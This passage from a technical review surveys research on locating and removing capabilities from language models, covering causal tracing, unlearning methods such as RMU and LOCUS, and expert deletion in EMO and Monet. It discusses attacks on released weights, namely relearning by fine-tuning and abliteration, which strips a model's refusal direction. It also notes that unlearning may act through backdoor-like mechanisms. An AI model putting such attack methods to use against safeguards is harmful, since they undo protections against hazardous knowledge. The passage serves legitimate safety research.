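They then tried to make the model give false answers using a method called ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward block. They tested this on 652 facts at nine layers. Edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing had found the fact, though they should have if location mattered. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase a fact instead of replacing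 it. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, it never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the hidden state, which is different from removing a fact. ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change in probability at every layer tested except the last, so its success at a layer is weak evidence that the fact was there. Their experiments measured only the model's outputs, so they don't show whether location matters for making a removal last.

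Other researchers have raised the same doubt about unlearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports that *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang, Lim and Kim, 2025) found that the parameters a method links to some knowledge are not necessarily the only ones that can be changed to make a model forget it. *LACUNA* (2026) also points out that nobody knows where an ordinary model keeps its knowledge. Comparing one localization method with another shows only whether they agree, so *LACUNA* provides a testbed in which researchers choose which parameters will store some knowledge before the model sees it.

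### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing finds the wrong components. It scores a component by its effect on the output, which favours components that turn a fact into an answer. In the account of recall they build on, some feed-forward blocks first add information about the subject to the hidden state, for instance that an athlete plays basketball. Later components extract this information and write the answer. If an edit changes only the later components, the fact is still in the hidden state, and the model may use it to answer a different question.

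To find the lookup stage for a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activity after each layer, then selected the feed-forward blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fine-tuned only those blocks to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing.

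The lookup edits carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. They were also harder to undo by retraining. Guo and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining each model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the lost facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20% after lookup edits. Probes showed that the causal-tracing edits had left the original sport almost perfectly readable in early layers.

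This suggests that the location of an edit affects how durable it is, which is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found about outputs. But the relearning result comes from one task with three possible answers. In a second dataset of more varied facts, retraining recovered nothing whichever components the researchers had edited, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. Finding the lookup stage also took manual analysis, and the probes worked because every answer was one of three sports, whereas knowledge of virology doesn't divide into a few fixed answers.

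### Attention heads that a skill depends on

For skills, the most striking evidence of localization comes from attention heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads whose removal does most damage to a skill. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding five by testing them one at a time, and repeating the search after each choice, takes 5,120 evaluations. Their method switches off many random sets of heads and infers the effect of each head from the scores:

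$$\min_{e} \; \sum_{m} \Big( s_m - s_0 - \sum_{j \in \mathrm{off}(m)} e_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |e_j|$$

Here $s_m$ is the score in evaluation $m$, $s_0$ is the baseline score, and $e_j$ is the unknown effect of switching off head $j$. The inner sum covers the heads that were off in evaluation $m$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, favours solutions in which few heads matter.

Suppose a model with four heads normally scores 80%. It scores 50% with heads 1 and 3 off, 50% with heads 2 and 3 off, and 80% with heads 2 and 4 off. The simplest explanation is that turning off head 3 lowers the score by 30 points and turning off the others has no effect. Three tests are enough to estimate four unknowns because the method assumes that most effects are zero. It also assumes that the effects add up, so it could miss heads that can substitute for each other.

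With only 100 evaluations, the method found five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 40.6 points and the average on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding drops were 60.5 points and 1.0 point. Removing the Llama heads found with GSM8K also lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Two of these heads accounted for most of the drop on GSM8K, and earlier research had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

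These heads are necessary for mathematics, but Bair and colleagues found that they are far from sufficient, since models that kept them and lost most other heads performed poorly. Removing these heads may therefore cut a connection to mathematical knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model, and further training could repair that connection. Bair and colleagues removed heads to locate skills, not to make a model forget them permanently.

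Hazardous knowledge was much harder to locate. No method Bair and colleagues tried produced a large drop in Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced WMDP scores to about the level of guessing. But MMLU scores also fell to that level, while the average of three other benchmarks barely changed. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles knowledge-based multiple-choice questions. A developer who tested only WMDP and those three benchmarks could easily have concluded that removing the head had deleted only hazardous knowledge.

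### A coding region that survives compression

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for individual weights instead. They scored each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$I(\theta_i) = \sum_d \left| \, \theta_i \sum_{x \in d} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the prediction error on text $x$ and $d$ runs over the parts of a collection of texts. The product of a weight and its gradient estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. For a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2, the estimate is 0.1. They took the top 0.5% of weights for computer code and left out any that were also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia articles. The remaining weights are the coding region.

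Setting the region's weights to zero stopped three models from solving any problem in HumanEval, a test of Python programming. The control zeroed the same number of other weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices.

| Model | Test | Intact | Region removed | Control removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming (HumanEval) | 62.8% | 0% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.5% | 18.0% | 74.5% |
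| Mistral-7B | Programming | 38.4% | 0% | 32.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 54.0% | 32.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Programming | 48.8% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 68.5% | 55.5% | 63.5% |

The choice of weights clearly mattered. The code used to find the region contained no Python, so the result carried over to a new programming language. This helps a developer who wants to remove coding ability completely, but hinders one who wants to remove one language and keep another. Performance on mathematics also fell, and Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

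They mainly wanted to know whether a map of the region stays valid when developers prepare a model for release. They tested 21 pairs of models. In most, the second model was a compressed copy of the first, with weights rounded to 4 bits or 30% of them removed. In the others, both models had learned from the same 500 examples, one by ordinary fine-tuning and the other with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights. In every pair, deleting the region found in the first model from the second reduced the second model's programming score to zero or nearly zero.

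However, a new search for the region in the second model typically found only about 60% of the same weights, and in one case 22%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different text gave an overlap of at least 92%. The weights found in the first model can therefore still show what to delete in the second, even if a new search would select a different set. This is encouraging for stability, although each result comes from a single run and the fine-tuning was light. The models were not retrained after the region was deleted, so it is unknown whether the removal would last.

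### Subjects, languages and directions

The parts that a search finds may not match the subject a developer has in mind. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics with its general-purpose version and selected the 1% of channels (single outputs of the model's weight matrices) whose activity differed most between the two. Mathematics and science shared 68% of these channels in English and 81% in Arabic, but English and Arabic mathematics shared only about 25%, so the selection depended more on language than on subject. If this holds for other methods, a developer who searches with English virology texts might find parts used for English science in general and miss those used for virology in Arabic.

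Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that looking for components is a mistake, because each component serves several capabilities and each capability uses many components. They instead train a small change to the weight matrices throughout a model, limited to two directions per matrix, until the model no longer gives right answers on the target task a higher probability than wrong ones. A penalty limits the change's effect on general text. They report that this removes the target capability and preserves others in a 1-billion-parameter model. But training a model to give right and wrong answers equal probability may not erase its knowledge of which are right.

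Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, combines components and directions, and has the most favourable results on hazardous knowledge. It pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps the activity of one component at a time between the two. LOCUS selects a component if the swap weakens the model's preference for the correct hazardous answer, or if the reverse swap strengthens it. It then finds the directions within these components that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and suppresses the part of them that the model does not use on general text.

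On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of performance on general benchmarks. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered the score to 39.8% and kept 87.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the LOCUS model still had over a third of its original above-chance accuracy. The top 20% of components accounted for 58% of the measured effect in this model, and the rest was spread widely. Further training on the target subject brought back much of the knowledge, though more slowly than with the alternatives that recovered most, and Das and Roy describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

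### Reflection's tests

In November 2026, two researchers at the AI company Reflection published a much more demanding set of tests. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that a developer could apply after discovering a dangerous capability in a finished model. It also had to withstand attacks on the released weights and leave neighbouring skills intact. They write the last two conditions as

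$$\Delta U(\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\,f} \; M_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the edited weights and $\Delta U$ is the damage to capabilities worth keeping. $M_f$ is the target score on questions of format $f$ after an attack $a$ within a given budget. "Cast" means rounding the weights to the precision used to run the model. A removal passes only if the score stays below $\tau$ for the worst combination of attack and format. The attacks were fine-tuning and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the direction a model uses to refuse requests.

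They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as geography, film directors and programming in Perl. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters, and most experiments used Qwen3-8B. When removing Perl, they allowed the share of problems solved in Python and in Bash to fall by at most 10 percentage points each, and the prediction error on general text to rise by at most 0.05 nats. Deleting Kum and colleagues' coding region raised the error on Wikipedia text by about 0.2 to 0.6 nats, depending on the model. The test texts differ, but the gap is large enough that this deletion would probably exceed the 0.05-nat limit.

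No method met all the requirements, partly because the results depended on the question format. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose answers and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct. When the true answer was on the list, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. They therefore still recognized the answers, but this would not have helped an attacker much, because over all 159 questions they did no better than the small model's most common answer. In a separate test of RMU, which scrambles hidden states on the target text, editing a late layer greatly weakened the models' ability to pick the right completion, but ranking the candidates by the probability of "Yes" still identified every true answer.

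Broad edits also failed suddenly. When RMU edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove Perl, the share of problems solved declined slowly at first, then fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Edits to several layers rarely reached the target without damaging other skills or truncating the model's replies. Edits to a single layer reached it without these side effects in all five runs, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance each time.

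Rounding can make a removal look better or worse than it is. Developers usually keep weights in a 32-bit format during training but often release them in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00001 disappears but one of 0.0001 survives. With two unlearning methods, the probability of correct Perl code fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved 16-bit models than in the 32-bit models. Rounding can also erase the effect of an attack. After the gentlest relearning attack, 82% of the recovered performance vanished in 16-bit tests. At learning rates ten or more times higher, nearly all of it remained in the runs that could be compared. Rounding therefore doesn't protect against relearning, but an evaluator who tries only a gentle attack could wrongly conclude that a removal is durable.

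A method that found exactly the part of a network responsible for a capability might avoid the choice between narrow and broad edits. Proud and Fram tested four methods intended to do this. Two were based on parameter decomposition, which rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces in the hope that each performs a separate function.

Proud and Fram could not cleanly remove facts from a model with 67 million parameters using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They added a training goal that rewarded pieces they could delete without side effects, and tried six settings on 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, while stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. Because the method failed even on the facts used to find the pieces, they did not test new facts or relearning.

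Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) did somewhat better on film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the pieces it found was more specific than deleting random pieces, clearly in one run and slightly in another. But accuracy fell by only 0.20 to 0.24, from 0.90, before accuracy on facts about other films also began to fall. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but Proud and Fram did not check for side effects at that level of removal, so this doesn't prove that RMU was better. They also skipped relearning attacks on tPD, because the same attacks had restored less than half of what RMU removed, and a failure to restore the facts would have been weak evidence that they were gone.

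The third method, PISCES, edits weights using features from sparse autoencoders. In tests on removing facts about Harry Potter and Ireland from Gemma-2-2b-it, attacks recovered the facts in most of the comparison models edited with RMU but not in the PISCES models. As a control, Proud and Fram applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features. Several of those models also resisted recovery, although the edits had removed less to begin with. The resistance may therefore come from how PISCES edits weights rather than from targeting the right features.

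The last method resets a model's initial numerical representations (embeddings) of particular names. Resetting the embeddings of 140 tokens in a small model reduced recall of related facts to 6%, and copying in the corresponding embeddings from another model restored it to 77–82%. The copied embeddings seem to contain facts themselves, since they also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model trained on filtered text, so it is unclear how much knowledge the reset removed. The method also needs a separate token for each name, and only one of 307 names checked in Qwen3 had one.

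Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot by itself justify releasing a model's weights. Their results support this for the methods they tried but are weaker evidence that localization is impossible. Two of the four localization experiments were inconclusive, and the comparison between tPD and RMU was incomplete. The models were also small, the target skills were harmless, and several results came from exploratory runs. Das and Roy report better results on Qwen3-8B, but they measured retained performance mainly with broad benchmarks, which can miss damage to a closely related skill such as Bash.

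### Readable neurons and removable capabilities

If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata argues, a developer might hope to use descriptions of the neurons to find the ones about viruses and delete them. The evidence that neurons are readable has become stronger. Cammarata traces much of the early evidence against this to the design of one image model, InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In models with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

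Sparse here means that few neurons matter for any one token. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that an MoE model chose for each token, and the prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In the dense Gemma 3 models, inneratom-ai had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of neurons to hold the error within the same limit. The selection changes from token to token, so a neuron that is unnecessary for one token may be essential for the next. Using few neurons per token therefore doesn't imply that a whole subject depends on a small, fixed set of them.

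A neuron can also have a clear function that serves unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely, which helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is easy to interpret, but deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also interfere with an answer about the Bible.

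Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute to a model's answers about viruses, and each has a single clear meaning. Fifty represent viruses specifically, and the other 950 represent things such as proteins, cell membranes and laboratory methods. Deleting all 1,000 would ruin much of the model's knowledge of biology. Deleting only the 50 would be selective, but the other 950 would still hold most of what the model needs to answer questions about viruses, and a little training might be enough to reconnect them. Better descriptions of the neurons would show the developer which ones are shared, but the model's other abilities would still depend on them.

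Readable neurons may be more useful for checking a removal than for carrying one out. To work out how different unlearning methods had lowered test scores, Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in published models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that unlearning that generalizes seems to work through "backdoor"-like mechanisms, where a backdoor is a hidden change in behaviour that certain inputs trigger. If hazardous questions trigger wrong answers through such a mechanism, the facts could still be in the weights, and a developer who found the neurons responsible would know of that possibility before releasing the model.

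## Pretraining for separable expert groups without labels

The removal methods described so far look for a part of a finished model to change or delete. A developer who has not yet pretrained the model can instead train it so that separable groups of experts form. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, did this with EMO, an MoE model they released in May 2026. They used no subject labels. The only extra information they gave the model was where each document begins and ends, because they assumed that most of a document concerns one subject.

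### One pool of experts per document

In a standard MoE layer, each token can use any expert in the layer. EMO restricts the choice during training.

1. The router scores every token $t$ in the document as usual, which gives a set of probabilities $p_t$.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, $\mathcal{D}$.
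3. The layer sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.
4. Each token uses the $k$ experts with the highest rescaled probabilities.

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \;\text{ for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

Suppose a layer has six experts, each token uses two, and the pool size is three. A very short document contains three tokens.

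| Token (invented scores) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "virus" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "the" | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "capsid" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The pool is A, B and C. A standard model would send "the" to E and B, but E is outside the pool. The scores of A, B and C for "the" add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The token therefore goes to B and A.

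Training therefore adjusts A on "the" as well as on "virus" and "capsid". Experts that often share a pool have to learn common words along with specialist ones, which helps the group work without the rest of the layer. Documents on similar subjects tend to have similar average scores, so their pools often overlap. The pressure to form groups comes from restricting each document to a pool. In the evolution experiments it came from changing goals, but here the task is always to predict the next token.

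The pool size must be chosen carefully. In shorter training runs, Wang and colleagues compared a model that always used pools of 32 experts with one whose pool size was chosen at random for each document, from 8 experts to the whole layer. The table shows the models' MMLU accuracy when different numbers of experts were kept.

| Pool size in training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
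|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Random | 33.7% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 38.1% |

The model with fixed pools had adapted to groups of exactly 32 experts, and it scored three points lower with all its experts than with a quarter of them. Random pool sizes solved this, and the final model uses them.

Load balancing also has to change. Suppose a model has four experts and sends each token to one of them ($k=1$), and one document uses only experts 1 and 2, equally often. The usual load-balancing loss, computed on that document alone, is $4 \times (\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12) = 2$, twice the minimum, so training pushes the document's tokens towards experts 3 and 4, which defeats the purpose of the pool. If a second document of the same length uses only experts 3 and 4, equally often, each expert receives a quarter of the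 tokens across both documents, and the loss for the first document becomes $4 \times (\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12) = 1$, the minimum. Wang and colleagues therefore count expert use across many documents on many processors. Training was unstable with the usual local count.

### The cost to the full model

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on a final 50 billion while lowering the learning rate. They also trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data, so differences between the two should come from the training method.

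| Test, using all experts | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored slightly lower than the other model on four of the five measures, though Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching. The same four were also lower in a pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens. The restriction probably lowers scores slightly, by up to about two points here. A developer might well accept that in return for modules that work.

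### Running the model on a few experts

To test the groups, Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into subject categories such as biology, law and mathematics. For each category, they ranked the experts in every layer by average routing probability on one set of questions, kept only the top-ranked ones, and tested the reduced model on other questions from the category. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about one point on average and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about three and the standard model about 15.

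These losses are small partly because EMO's full score of 42.8% on MMLU is only 17.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing. With 16 of its 128 experts it scored 39.9%, which keeps 84% of that margin, and with 8 experts it scored 36.1%, which keeps 62%. EMO still does far better than the standard model, but "near full performance" would overstate the results of the smallest groups.

The choice of experts mattered, because randomly chosen groups soon did no better than guessing as they shrank. A single test item, with worked examples in its prompt, was enough to choose a group about as good as one chosen with the full set. The pruning method of Dong and colleagues, which also considers the size of each expert's output, worked about equally well on EMO. In the standard model, it improved the larger groups but the smaller ones still failed, so a poor method of choosing experts doesn't fully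 explain that model's problem.

In the shorter runs, small groups from EMO matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch when tested on single subjects, but did worse than those models on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes many subjects. This is expected if each group holds a limited range of knowledge.

Developers with an existing MoE model may not need to retrain it from scratch. Wang and colleagues took the standard model, already trained on 1 trillion tokens, and applied the pool restriction only in the final training phase of 50 billion tokens.

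| Experts kept | EMO: MMLU | Restriction added at the end: MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

With a quarter of the experts, the model restricted late in training lost 3.5 points, while the standard model lost more than 10. Applying the restriction for about 5% of training was enough to produce much of the effect.

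### Subjects in later layers

Wang and colleagues also clustered tokens by how the router treated them, using the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents. EMO's 32 clusters included health and wellness, US politics, and film and book reviews, while the standard model's included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In an example from their announcement of the model, nearly all the tokens in a health article fall into EMO's health cluster, whereas the standard model most often assigns them to a cluster of possessives and definite articles. A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, so they are only a rough guide to what the clusters contain.

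Wang and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on 20 million web documents that another project had sorted into 24 subjects. They averaged the routing probabilities for each subject and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two subjects use the experts in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO the subjects were much easier to tell apart, especially in the later layers, with similarities below 0.4.

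The early layers of both models showed little separation by subject, which could be a serious problem for deletion. Guo and colleagues could still read athletes' sports from the early layers of dense models after edits elsewhere had changed the answers, so some factual knowledge may be in the layers where EMO's experts are least specialized. Deleting virology experts only in the later layers might therefore leave some virology knowledge in place, and deleting experts in the early layers would probably damage other subjects.

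### Keeping a group is different from deleting it

All of these tests keep one group and discard the rest, so they measure whether the group is sufficient for a capability, not whether it contains all of it. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, that developers could disable the experts associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, or expose biomedical knowledge only to some users. They do not test this in the main paper or its appendices.

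The random groups come closest to such a test. A model running on only a random quarter of its experts lacks about three quarters of those it uses most for biology, and it scores poorly on biology. But it also lacks three quarters of the experts it uses for everything else, including reading a question and choosing an answer, so the low score could come from that general damage. A real deletion would remove one group and leave the other experts, at least 75% of the total, running.

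Knowledge would probably survive, because nothing in the training objective discourages copies. The restriction makes each group learn common words for itself, and it could duplicate specialist knowledge in the same way. A virology paper, a news report about an epidemic and a history of vaccination might use three different pools, each of which learns something about viruses.

The random pool sizes also make the restriction looser than it sounds. Sizes from 8 to 127 are equally likely, so the average pool contains 67.5 experts, more than half the layer, and only about 21% of documents are confined to 32 experts or fewer. Much of the learning may still be concentrated in a document's highest-scoring experts, because they are in its pool whatever the size and each token uses only eight experts. But many virology documents can also train experts that a developer would not include in a virology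 module.

One small experiment suggests that other experts take part when they are available. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but still performed worse than the group alone. If the router had sent all the relevant tokens to the returned group, the two should have performed about equally.

Knowledge could also remain in EMO's attention weights and shared expert, which the pools do not restrict. The shared expert may be easy to do without. Among the models with fixed pools of 32, the one without a shared expert scored 37.2% with 32 experts kept, and the one with it scored 36.6%. After fine-tuning, the two were within a point of each other at every size. A developer who wanted to delete subjects could leave out the shared expert so that knowledge has one fewer place to remain.

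### An experiment that would settle it

EMO and its standard counterpart are both public, so researchers could run most of the necessary experiment without any pretraining.

1. Choose several subjects on which EMO scores well above chance, each with a close neighbour, such as virology and immunology. Measure prediction error on new documents as well as accuracy on questions, since accuracy has so little room to fall.
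2. Rank the experts by how much more the router uses them for the target than for other subjects. Ranking by use alone would also select experts that serve every subject.
3. Delete the top 8, 16, 32 and 64 experts in each layer and keep all the others. Repeat this in the later layers only.
4. Delete equal numbers of random experts, and carry out the same deletions in the standard model.
5. Retrain every version briefly on the target subject, with several amounts of data. Compare the speed of relearning with an EMO model that never saw the subject in pretraining.

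Only the last step requires much compute, and a run of 130 billion tokens might be enough for it if researchers apply the deletions to a model of the same size and training length.

If deletion lowered the target score to about the never-trained model's level, hurt the neighbour no more than random deletion did, and slowed relearning to the never-trained model's speed, EMO's groups would be removable modules. If the target score hardly fell, the other experts must hold usable copies of the capability. If the score fell sharply but returned after a few examples, deletion might only have disrupted the model, because EMO always had its highest-scoring experts available in training and removing them puts it in an unfamiliar state.

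### Deleting subjects from Monet

Researchers have also tried deletion on Monet, another model that forms its experts without subject labels. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary experts mix unrelated topics because there are too few of them. Monet has 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separately would be impractical, so each layer stores two sets of 512 half-experts. Every pairing of one half from each set counts as an expert, which gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage even use of the experts and confident choices by the router.

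Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability for it was at least twice as high on that subject as on any other. They then removed each subject's experts in turn from a 1.4-billion-parameter Monet model and tested it on 14 MMLU subjects. They did something similar to OLMoE and to a dense model of about Monet's size. The averages below are over the 14 removals.

| Model | Points lost in the target subject | Points lost in other subjects |
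|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Removal from Monet was by far the most selective. No expert in OLMoE met the rule for belonging to a subject, so Park and colleagues used a looser one, which makes the comparison less fair. OLMoE's lack of qualifying experts also fits the other evidence that standard experts serve many subjects.

But the removals from Monet were far from complete. The biology score fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, so the model kept 70% of its margin over guessing. The health score fell from 38.5% to 35.3%, so it kept 76%. Chemistry fell to the level of guessing, but it had started less than five points above that level. The side effects were also uneven. Removing the biology experts lowered the health score by 1.9 points, far more than the average drop in other subjects, while removing the health experts did not lower the biology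 score. Removing the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points.

The results were much stronger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained another version of Monet on code and removed the experts for one language at a time. The scores are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Share of experts removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
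|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |

Python, PHP and Lua almost disappeared with little damage to the rest. This is a finer separation than Kum and colleagues found in dense models, where removing a coding region located without any Python still removed Python. JavaScript had the most experts removed but lost the least ability, which is a reason not to judge completeness by the number of experts removed.

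In the examples that Park and colleagues print, the model without its Python experts responded to one unfinished Python function with a C-style program and to another with a list of commands for starting a web server. It seems to have lost the ability, or the tendency, to continue in Python while keeping its general programming skill, as its scores in the other languages confirm. This is a success if the goal is to remove Python itself, but it is less encouraging for removing hazardous knowledge, which a model could express in many languages and formats.

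Removing behaviour that isn't tied to a single subject, such as toxicity, was harder. Park and colleagues looked for experts whose use rose with the toxicity of the text. Before any were removed, 93% of provocative prompts produced at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered this to 77%, with no change in average benchmark scores. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56%, and the benchmark average fell by about one point.

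Removing an expert from Monet also leaves its parameters in the model. Each half-expert belongs to 512 experts, so removal only blocks one pairing, and both halves remain in use in other experts. Anyone with the weights could unblock the pairing, and Park and colleagues report no relearning tests. Their method seems better suited to controlling access on a developer's own servers than to a public release.

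### Objectives that separate parts without grouping subjects

An older model had much the same aim as EMO. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, replaced the usual load-balancing loss with one based on entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}} = H(m \mid x) - H(m)$$

$H(m)$ measures how evenly a batch of tokens uses the modules, and $H(m \mid x)$ measures how widely the router spreads its probability for a single token. With four modules, the loss is $0 - 2 = -2$ bits if the router is certain about every token and uses all the modules equally. If it gives every module the same probability for every token, the loss is $2 - 2 = 0$. Training therefore favours confident choices and balanced use. The loss does not require modules to specialize in subjects, since a router that sorted tokens by their first letter into equal-sized groups could do equally well.

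Even so, different kinds of text activated more distinct sets of experts than in a model with a common load-balancing loss. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned ModuleFormer on Python with a second loss that favours using few modules, and discarded the modules that the model seldom used. They could remove 40–50% of the parameters without lowering its score on programming problems. Unlike EMO, ModuleFormer also divides its attention heads into modules, so a developer could prune some attention weights along with the experts. But the test again measured only what the remaining modules could do. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than standard MoE models, and its performance fell sharply once they kept less than 40% of the experts.

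Developers can also separate the weights of a dense network directly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons in a layer into equal clusters before training, without regard to function, and rewarded the network for keeping its connections inside them. Their measure is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{inside clusters}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

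If two connections inside clusters have weights of 3 and two between clusters have weights of 1, $C$ is $18/20 = 0.9$. In an ordinary image classifier, the best division found into two clusters reached only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With the reward, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly while its clusters became completely separate.

Separation made the network's circuits smaller. For each of ten image classes, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that the classifier did not need to recognize that class. The remaining circuits were 61% larger on average in networks trained without the reward for separation. They also found clusters that seemed to specialize, including one that was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer. But in a later version of the paper, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, they report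 smaller circuits without more task specialization. Béna and Goodman also found, in small networks, that separating the connections did not by itself separate the functions. Smaller circuits leave an auditor with less to examine, but a developer who deleted one of these clusters could still remove parts of several unrelated skills.

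## Training labelled capabilities into removable modules

EMO and Monet form groups of experts without subject labels, so a developer has to find the virology experts after training. With assigned modularity, the developer labels the virology text and uses it to train a part of the network chosen in advance, so there is no need to search.

A developer with those labels could instead use data filtering, which leaves the labelled text out of training. Researchers usually treat filtering as the standard to match because fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning.

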